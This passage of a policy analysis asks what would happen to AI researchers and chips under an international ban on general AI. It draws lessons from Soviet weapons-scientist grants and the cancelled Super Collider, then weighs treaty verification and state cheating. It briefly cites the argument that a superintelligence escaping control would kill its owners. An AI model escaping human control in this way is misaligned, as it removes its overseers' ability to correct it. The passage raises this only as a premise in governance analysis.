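Foreign recruiters tried to hire scientists from the former Soviet Union. A Hong Kong company advertised "detailed files of hundreds of former Soviet Union experts" in 1993, and in 1998 journalists reported that Iran was offering Russian biologists $5,000 a month. A senior scientist had been earning less than $50 a month in 1992. But the mass exodus that newspapers had predicted never happened. About 4,100 Russian researchers were working abroad on temporary assignments in 1996, and Schweitzer guessed that several hundred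 of them were in countries that worried the West.

### Paying the scientists to stay

The main Western response was the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in Moscow, which the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to set up in 1992. According to Alessi and Lehman's *Science in the Pursuit of Peace* (1998), translating the agreement into all the EU's languages delayed it long enough for Russia's parliament, which was feuding with President Boris Yeltsin, to block it. The center did not approve its first projects until March 1994, more than two years after the Soviet Union collapsed.

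The center grew quickly, and by 1998 it had funded 593 projects, worth nearly $175 million and involving 21,000 scientists and engineers. A team would propose a civilian project, such as research on reactor safety or cancer drugs. The team's government had to approve the proposal before the funding countries reviewed it. The center then paid each scientist directly rather than through the institute. Senior weapons scientists received $20 to $22 a day, tax free, when the average Russian wage was about $4 a day.

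The grant work was mostly part-time. The National Research Council heard that grants covered about half of a typical researcher's time. GAO reported that in 2000, three quarters of the senior scientists on US-funded projects worked on them for four and a half months or less, and that the State Department knew little about what they did for the rest of the year. Many still belonged to institutes that made weapons. The center's officials said they aimed only to give people a reason not to sell their skills abroad, and had never aimed to stop all weapons work in Russia.

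The grants may also have helped keep the institutes going. A later GAO review of a similar American program covered projects involving about 6,450 scientists, more than half of whom claimed no weapons experience. Officials at ten Russian and Ukrainian institutes said the program helped them recruit and keep younger scientists, although Congress had funded it for the opposite purpose.

The best evidence on whether the money worked is a survey of more than 600 physicists, biologists and chemists at 20 Russian institutes. Ball and Gerber (2005), in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, report that about a fifth would consider working in a "rogue" state. The Wilson Center gives the overall figure as 21%, and breaks it down by whether people had received Western grants:

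| Group | Would consider moving to Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea |
|---|---|
| Had received a Western grant | 12% |
| Had not applied, or had applied without success | 25% |

Halving the share who would consider leaving is a large effect for $20 a day. But the grants went to people who could write a good proposal and had contacts in the West, not to scientists chosen at random. Such people may have been less tempted by Iran to begin with. The State Department's program for the center also paid for the survey. The atomic energy ministry would not let the researchers into its institutes, so the sample left out the ministry's nuclear weapons designers.

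Scientists with experience of weapons research were no more or less willing to go than the others. Older people, women and those living around Moscow were less willing.

Far fewer people went than the survey might suggest. Even if all of Schweitzer's several hundred had been core weapons specialists, they would have made up only about 1% of the 60,000. People could consider a move without committing to anything, while moving to Tehran meant leaving home, defying the security services and possibly helping a dangerous regime. For an American researcher, a defense job at home would be a much smaller step, so the gap between what people say and do should be narrower. The Russian case is still a reason to be careful with surveys of AI researchers' willingness to do military work.

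Most of the projects had no commercial success. Officials on both sides had expected Russia's economy to recover within a few years and provide permanent jobs, so they funded projects for a year or two at a time. The recovery took longer, and many grants ended with nobody to take over the work. Russia announced in 2010 that it would withdraw from the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC), and the Moscow office closed in July 2015, according to ISTC's *Withdrawal of the Russian Federation from the Agreement*. The ISTC counted 60,000 people at 600 Russian institutions who had taken part by then.

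### The Superconducting Super Collider

The Super Collider would have been the world's most powerful particle accelerator, in a 54-mile underground ring around Waxahachie, Texas. Its estimated cost rose from $4.4 billion to at least $11 billion, and Congress canceled it in October 1993, when workers had finished about 14.5 miles of tunnel.

The SSC laboratory employed about 2,100 people. Between Thanksgiving and Christmas it sent termination notices to nearly 2,000 of them, according to Physics Today's *After Agonizing Death in the Family, Particle Physics Faces Grim Future* (1994). Congress set aside $640 million for an orderly shutdown. The terms, reprinted in AIP's *Congressional Language Terminating the SSC* (1993), allowed full-time staff up to 90 days' pay from the date of their notice and help with moving, but most of the money went to other expenses.

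After the Supercollider was cancelled, there were few jobs in the same field. John Peoples, who ran both the shutdown and Fermilab, an accelerator laboratory near Chicago, said Fermilab would hire 18 of the project's 150 high-energy physicists. Physicists who already had university posts were much safer. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Supercollider's Cancellation Changes Physicists' Lives*, most of the Harvard professors involved could return to other projects, but the university laid off two engineers.

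A committee led by Robert White, president of the National Academy of Engineering, urged Texas to keep a core team of perhaps 100 scientists and engineers, at $20 million to $30 million a year, until somebody decided what to do with the site. Some of the best staff were already leaving, and the committee thought only a few months remained to act.

Physics Today's *Waxahachie Site Finds No Takers as SSC Physicists Move On* (1995) reports that the last of the Superconducting Super Collider's 190 physicists with doctorates left in June 1995, 20 months after the project was cancelled. Another figure, 150, probably covers a narrower group. By one estimate, about half the physicists had found work outside physics by late 1994. Fred Gilman, a senior manager, became a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. Jim Dunlea, who had worked on one of the detectors, was at Fidelity Investments within four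 months, through a consulting firm whose president was a former physicist. George Yost taught himself Visual BASIC and looked for contract work.

The site did even worse. People proposed 30 or 40 uses for it, and the Energy Department reviewed nine but had no money for any of them. Texas canceled a planned cancer treatment center in May 1995 because the legislature would not pay to run it. Local schools got about $2 million worth of furniture, office equipment and portable buildings. A chemical company finally bought the main site in 2012.

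Defense programs could not hire many of these physicists. The Cold War had just ended, and Lawrence Livermore, one of the two laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, had cut its budget by about 12% and reduced its staff. The Strategic Defense Initiative, which had attracted physicists in the 1980s despite thousands of pledges to refuse its money, ended under that name in the same year as the collider. Ten years earlier, some of the people who went to Wall Street might well have gone into missile defense.

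### What decided where people and equipment went

The four cases differ on several conditions that a ban on general AI would also involve.

| Case | Permitted military use nearby | State owned staff and plant | Civilian jobs | Who paid for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battlecruisers, 1922 | Yes: carriers, later cruisers | Ships, and some of the yards | Some for yards, none for hulls | Navies, in full |
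| US biological weapons, 1969 | Yes: defensive research | Yes | Yes, after the government created them | The FDA, the National Cancer Institute and the Army |
| Soviet weapons, 1991 | Yes, but with little money | Yes | Mostly outside science | Foreign governments, part-time |
| Super Collider, 1993 | Hardly any | Plant yes, staff through a contractor | Yes, about half outside physics | Congress, for up to 90 days |

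Having a permitted military use readily available mattered more for equipment than for people. Hulls became aircraft carriers because a navy could use most of what was already built, while neither an army nor anyone else could use the collider's tunnel. Arzamas-16 still had weapons work to do but lost a fifth of its staff because pay had collapsed.

State ownership made it simple to move a whole group at once. The scientists at Pine Bluff already worked for the federal government, so moving them to the FDA was an administrative matter between two agencies. The collider's staff also depended on federal money, but a consortium of universities employed them, so no official could transfer them to Livermore, even if Livermore had wanted them.

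Whether a team stayed together seems to have depended mostly on whether someone paid its wages until the new work was ready. Pine Bluff's staff could stay where they were until the FDA was ready for them, over a year after the ban. The Super Collider's staff had 90 days, and most of the people who could have carried out the proposals for the site were gone before the proposals had been reviewed. The Soviet institutes fell in between. They kept people on their books at wages that hardly anyone could live on, and the foreign grants came after many of the most employable had left.

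In both Russia and Texas, the most able people were the first to leave for civilian jobs. The jobs didn't have to be especially good to attract them. Trading goods in Moscow in 1993 paid, even though it was a poor use of a physicist's skills.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Two of the four closures ended weapons programs, and the naval treaty stopped one kind of warship. Governments then had to find other work for the staff and other uses for the ships. An AI ban would mostly idle civilian staff and machines, and the military would have to recruit the staff and obtain the machines. The Super Collider was the only civilian program, and it closed while the military was shrinking. None of the cases therefore shows what happens when a large civilian field closes while defense budgets are growing and defense programs are hiring.

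Frontier labs are private companies, so the government could not reassign their staff as it did at Pine Bluff. Unlike the Super Collider's laboratory, whose only remaining work was its own closure, the AI labs would still have existing models to sell, so they could keep many researchers in other roles.

The ISTC could influence a Russian scientist's choices with $20 a day because that was five times the average wage. Five times the average American wage is roughly $350,000 a year, only about a third of what a typical frontier AI researcher earns now. Even if a ban cut salaries, a modest grant would influence a rich researcher much less than it would a scientist repairing VCRs to get by. Proposals to pay AI researchers during a ban have to account for this difference.

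AI researchers are also more international. The Russian scientists in the survey felt a strong sense of national duty, which probably kept many of them at home. An Indian or Chinese citizen at an American lab may feel no such duty toward the Pentagon, and usually couldn't get a security clearance. On the other hand, a worldwide ban on general AI would leave researchers no equivalent place to continue their work, whereas a physicist who wanted to stay in the field after 1993 could hope to join an experiment at CERN, the European laboratory near Geneva, where as many as a fifth of the physicists were already American.

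The United States has roughly 3,000 frontier researchers, about a twentieth of Schweitzer's 60,000 and not many more than the collider's total staff. A few large employers could therefore change the outcome in a way that no single employer could in Russia.

History is least useful for predicting what would happen to the machines. Converting the half-built battlecruiser Lexington into a carrier took more than five years in a shipyard, and Detrick's fermentation tower never became a good cancer laboratory. A data center can run a different model without being rebuilt, so even with the wait for security approval, the military could get idle chips much faster than the navies got their carriers. But civilian customers, which a half-built battlecruiser didn't have, could get the chips at least as fast.

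A converted data center can also be converted back. Nobody could easily turn Lexington into a battlecruiser once it had a flight deck, so foreign navies could tell from a distance what it was. Chips that analyze drone footage one week could train a forbidden model the next, so Scher and colleagues want inspectors to keep checking how the chips are used after counting them.

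## Could the ban's own terms stop or steer the movement?

The MIRI draft agreement wouldn't stop defense programs from hiring former lab staff or renting idle chips. It restricts general AI no matter who builds it, and none of its articles deals with weapons. Its inspections could still slow the movement of staff and chips into defense, because a rival would expect to find forbidden research in a secret defense program.

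### What the research rules allow

Article VIII encourages research on particular applications and ends its list of them with "other specialized applications." Scher and colleagues neither mention nor exclude weapons there, so a defense ministry could argue that both matching phone records and guiding a drone qualify, as long as the work doesn't advance general cognitive ability.

Some targeting software might fall entirely outside the treaty. Scher and colleagues think their definition of AI may be too broad, and they want it to exclude "obviously-safe computer systems such as spellcheck or image recognition systems." That exclusion might cover software that finds tanks in infrared video, since it is an image recognition system.

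The draft would constrain cyber programs more, because better hacking models depend on the general training methods it restricts. A cyber unit might need a ruling before trying a new kind of reinforcement learning, and the ruling would come from a division of the treaty's technical body in which every member state has a representative. An American unit would therefore have to describe a secret project to Chinese officials. Most units would probably drop the idea or go ahead without asking.

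Large training runs raise the same difficulty. A developer whose training run exceeds 10^22 FLOP must give inspectors supervised access to all its code and data, and copies of the model on request. The commentary anticipates that some of the data will be classified, and calls for access logs and protection against leaks. Inspectors may not take storage devices away. Even so, few generals would let a rival's inspectors look through the images used to train a targeting system. Most narrow models need less than 10^22 FLOP, so this rule would mainly affect large models trained on satellite images or radio intercepts.

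### Inspections at military data centers

Under Article VII, inspectors continuously check what the chips at every declared site are doing. They can use cameras, measure power, heat and network traffic, or rerun some of the owner's declared jobs to see whether the results match. Power readings can help distinguish training from inference without revealing what the chips are processing, but rerunning a job requires the model and its data.

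Sensitive sites can get more automated checks and fewer visits from foreign inspectors. Scher and colleagues accept that armed forces and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring, but would still require proof that the chips aren't doing dangerous AI work. They also concede that different rules for different sites could look unfair and weaken the agreement.

Surveillance would be the easiest defense use to fit into this system. It is mostly inference, so an agency could still transcribe phone calls with slow cables between its chips. Inspectors could also limit the precision of a site's arithmetic to tell AI work from other computing, which might help a laboratory that used its chips only for weapons physics.

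Running cyber agents is also inference, but agents that write and test code can look a lot like automated AI research. *The Closing Window* (2026), which considers similar rules, would leave the use of existing models unmonitored because those models are not catastrophically dangerous. If developers created more dangerous models before a ban, monitors would have to look for forbidden work such as AI research, or allow only approved models to run. Under a late ban, monitors could therefore check or restrict how a cyber unit uses its own agents.

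The rules on moving chips would expose defense programs more than slow them. Owners must give 14 days' notice of any transfer and get the technical body's approval, which is presumed for sales within member countries. If the Army bought servers from a lab and installed them at Fort Bliss, China would know two weeks before the move. An agency could avoid that exposure by renting the chips where they stood, since the register of chips doesn't list the customers using them.

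### Keeping track of former researchers

Under Article IX, the United States and China would interview researchers who had worked on restricted topics and monitor where they were employed. They would also place auditors in organizations that used to do AI research or whose projects are hard to distinguish from restricted research. A frontier lab that moved its pretraining team to a defense contract would qualify for auditors because of its past AI research alone.

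*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with a research ban. It treats people as high-risk if their lawful work resembles forbidden research or if they have the expertise to do that research. A former reinforcement learning researcher in a cyber unit could meet both criteria.

Interviews would work reasonably well for unclassified jobs. But a Chinese official might ask a former OpenAI engineer what she does at the National Security Agency, and she could go to prison for answering fully. The draft lets her government supervise the interview, and its representative would presumably stop her from answering.

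Employment records would show where former pretraining researchers had gone. With only a few thousand names to follow, a rival could count how many had joined each defense contractor. Some contractors might avoid hiring them, since each hire would attract inspectors and probably foreign spies. The records would discourage the researchers less, because inspectors would follow them into civilian AI jobs too.

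Auditors would have trouble getting into classified offices. An AI system could instead read a contractor's code and report only whether it breaks the rules. Scher points out that auditors would need to know that the system has seen all the code and that nobody can trick it.

Article X protects whistleblowers by canceling nondisclosure contracts that would stop them from reporting violations and by offering asylum to them and their families. Scher and colleagues think this is especially useful for military facilities, which other intelligence might not reach. The technical body must share everything it learns with both the US and Chinese governments. An agency running a secret program would therefore hesitate to hire anyone who feared superintelligence enough to report a suspicion. That would exclude some safety-minded lab staff, including people who might otherwise accept defensive work.

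The draft also provides for surprise inspections, with access to the suspected site within 24 hours and no more than 20 a year in any one country. But the treaty's executive council must approve each one by consensus, and its first two members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own bases. A veto would look suspicious, though a government might accept the suspicion to protect a real weapons secret.

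### Why secret programs would alarm rivals

In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk for the AI safety research group FAR.AI, Scher (2025) described how both governments might cheat. Before inspectors arrived, each could divert some chips and "grab some of their top scientists" for a secret project. Scher called verification of the research ban one of the plan's weak points.

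The fear is reasonable, because inventing general methods takes very little computing. Scher's 2026 paper cites an estimate that developers needed fewer than eight H100s for about half of the innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and the draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. Confirming that an idea works at full scale takes far more chips, and inspectors reviewing the code at a large site might notice an unfamiliar method. They would be less likely to notice it at a military site with lighter checks.

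Outsiders could not tell whether 200 former pretraining researchers at a closed defense site were writing drone software or continuing their old work. When researchers stop publishing, that alone can raise suspicion. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin urging work on a bomb. Lists of former AI researchers would make a similar disappearance much easier to spot.

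Secrecy in defense programs would undermine the trust on which the treaty depends. A government that wanted the ban to last would therefore have good reason to keep some people out of classified work, even though the treaty allows them to do it.

The conflict would be mild for weapons work. Pretraining specialists would cause the most suspicion, but they are among the least useful people to a drone program. Computer-vision and performance engineers would worry a rival less, and they can do much of their work in an unclassified office that auditors could visit. Verification would interfere most with cyber work, which is the defense work that best suits the labs' staff. Engineers who train models to find software flaws are useful there because they know how to improve a general model.

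### Would states give up military AI?

Many critics doubt that governments would accept inspections like these. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) argues that the United States, China, Russia and other powers don't trust each other enough to stop. It adds that they wouldn't want to show foreigners their most advanced software and hardware, and that the supposed military advantages of leading in AI would give each a strong reason to cheat.

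Discussing a different plan in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that two governments may both fear uncontrolled AI and still disagree about who keeps the technological lead and who inspects infrastructure linked to the military.

Scher replies in the FAR.AI talk that superintelligence wouldn't give anyone a military advantage, because if it escaped control, it would kill its owners along with everyone else. That argument may persuade a government to give up general AI, but it gives no reason to give up drones, which don't threaten their owners in this way. Scher and colleagues expect militarily powerful states to join only if the treaty suits their security interests. If enough of them ever sign a ban, its text will probably leave them largely free to build specialized weapons.

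Nuclear inspections offer a precedent for a military exemption. The standard agreement under the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a state take nuclear material out of inspection for a military purpose other than bombs, such as powering a submarine. The state has to report how much it has taken but doesn't have to reveal anything classified about the use. An AI treaty could similarly let a military declare 20,000 chips without saying what it uses them for. Arms control experts have long worried that a state could use the nuclear exemption to hide bomb material, and a military could switch chips to a different use much faster than it could switch reactor fuel.

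Governments might accept a few narrow limits. Brookings' *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years?* describes a joint statement in which the American and Chinese presidents pledged to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and suggests that it could lead to agreement on certain other military uses. Scher and colleagues build on the statement in a possible first step toward their treaty, a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, banks, hospitals or elections. A country that made this promise could still hire hackers and prepare to retaliate.

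*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) goes further and proposes monitoring the computing that countries use to develop military AI. It suggests that computing is a better guide to risk in military systems than in AI generally. That seems doubtful for narrow weapons, since Swift, a drone-racing AI, was trained on a single graphics card and beat champion pilots.

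### Other proposals for idle staff and chips

Few proposals discuss defense jobs. Scher's talk covers interviews, auditors and limits on defection like those governments already use to keep intelligence staff from joining an enemy, but it doesn't include a plan for where the researchers should work. Limits on defection would cut off job offers from countries outside the ban, so defense recruiters at home would face less competition.

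A plan from the AI Futures Project would idle far fewer people. The group's *AI 2040* recommends that the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. According to *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, each country would move its chips to sites the other could audit. Existing companies would keep training models there, under a capability limit that the two governments would raise together, so most researchers would keep their present work.

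The planners consider defense programs mainly as a way to cheat on the ban. They expect to trace about 98.5% of existing chips, and they assume that each side hides the rest and uses them to train the most dangerous military AI it can. They calculate that such a project would take more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage.

*Additional research for Plan A*, a follow-up post, quotes an estimate that China could secretly divert 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing if it started a year before the deal. A commenter on the post gives the median as 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for detection. That figure assumes the world will have many more chips than it does today, but it is more than seven times the generous estimate of 200,000 H100s for narrow defense programs. A state that could hide that many chips wouldn't need idle commercial ones for those programs.

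The post also relays a criticism from Tom Davidson, who studies rapid AI progress. Davidson calls computing that a treaty keeps out of AI research "dry tinder," because its owners could quickly redirect it to that research if the agreement collapsed. Chips that were idled by a ban and then went to the military would carry the same risk, and the armed forces would already control them.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the Oxford Martin School, concludes that with serious effort, countries could verify each other's compliance with rules for AI in data centers within a few years, partly by installing special hardware. If the ban came first, defense programs could take over many of the idle chips before inspectors could reliably check their use.

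### Measures that could slow or redirect the movement

Governments could add several measures to a ban. Most would affect people more than machines, because defense programs would need very little of the idle computing.

| Measure | Likely effect on defense programs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Paying idled researchers to do civilian work | Fewer recruits, if the money comes early | $1.75 billion a year for 5,000 people |
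| Destroying surplus chips | Small, unless nearly all of them go | Up to $140 billion for 4.5 million chips |
| Limiting chip production | Small for several years | Scarcer computing for civilians later |
| Reserving chips for civilian science | Small for machines, larger for people | $88 million to $1.75 billion a year per 100,000 H100s |
| Declaring military AI sites | More visible, but not much smaller | Shows a rival what to attack |

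The first estimate assumes $350,000 a year for each researcher, about five times the average American wage. The total is roughly what Anthropic spent on its employees in a single quarter of 2026. Paying only the frontier researchers in the United States, who number about 3,000, would cost about $1 billion a year. If this kept all of the 140 to 820 likely defense recruits in civilian work, it would cost between $1.3 million and $7.5 million a year per recruit. The government couldn't tell in advance which researchers would join defense programs, so it would have to pay many who would never have joined.

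The grants would need a clear purpose. As a model for keeping unemployed experts out of restricted research, Scher and colleagues mention the International Science and Technology Center, which paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do civilian work. They also cite Project Overcast, in which the United States hired German rocket engineers after World War II. Many of those engineers went on to build missiles for the US Army. A defense job could keep a researcher out of forbidden AI work just as well as a civilian grant, so a fund meant to limit weapons work would have to prohibit that work explicitly. It would also need to pay for full-time work, or researchers could take defense contracts on the side.

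Destroying chips would be a blunt way to limit defense programs. If the United States destroyed 90% of its five million or so AI chips, the remaining 500,000 would still be more than twice the generous estimate of what narrow defense programs could use. At the 2025 price of an H100, the destroyed chips would be worth about $140 billion, though a ban would probably lower their value. Scher and colleagues note that destruction would give other countries more time to react if one country broke the ban, but they don't think the benefit clearly justifies the cost.

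Switching chips off is cheaper than destroying them and easier to reverse. Inspectors would have to keep checking that the chips stayed off, and the owner could turn them back on if the treaty failed. As a safeguard, the draft treaty counts broken and surplus chips as working until inspectors certify their destruction, and it bars owners from selling the parts without permission. A lab therefore couldn't write off a few thousand servers and quietly pass them to an intelligence agency.

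Limits on chip production would take years to matter, because existing chips would keep running. Under the draft, a limit would allow for replacing old chips and for some growth in approved uses. If defense counted as an approved use, or if military orders went first under the Defense Production Act, civilian users would run short before the Pentagon did. China might also refuse a limit that made its own shortage permanent, and the executive council can't impose one without China's agreement.

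Reserving chips for science could cost very little, because the owner of an idle site might rent them out for 10 cents an hour each, enough to cover the electricity. Renting 100,000 H100s for a year would then cost $88 million, compared with $1.75 billion at $2 an hour. Reserving these chips would barely affect the supply for weapons, but it would give pretraining researchers large lawful projects in biology or climate science. The draft allows exceptions for medicine but reserves no computing for it.

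Declared lists of military AI sites would steer the movement more than they would reduce it. Under the START I treaty of 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the coordinates of their strategic weapons in a classified annex. Scher and colleagues suggest similar confidential reports as an early step toward the agreement they propose. These would be yearly and cover the purpose, hardware and location of the most consequential AI systems. If governments put former lab staff only at listed sites, a rival could at least count them and ask for checks there.

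Generals would worry about handing over such a list because Article XII of the draft lets members sabotage or bomb the hardware of a country they credibly suspect of building superintelligence. A list would also miss many weapons projects, since a team can train a target recognition model on a cluster too small to declare.
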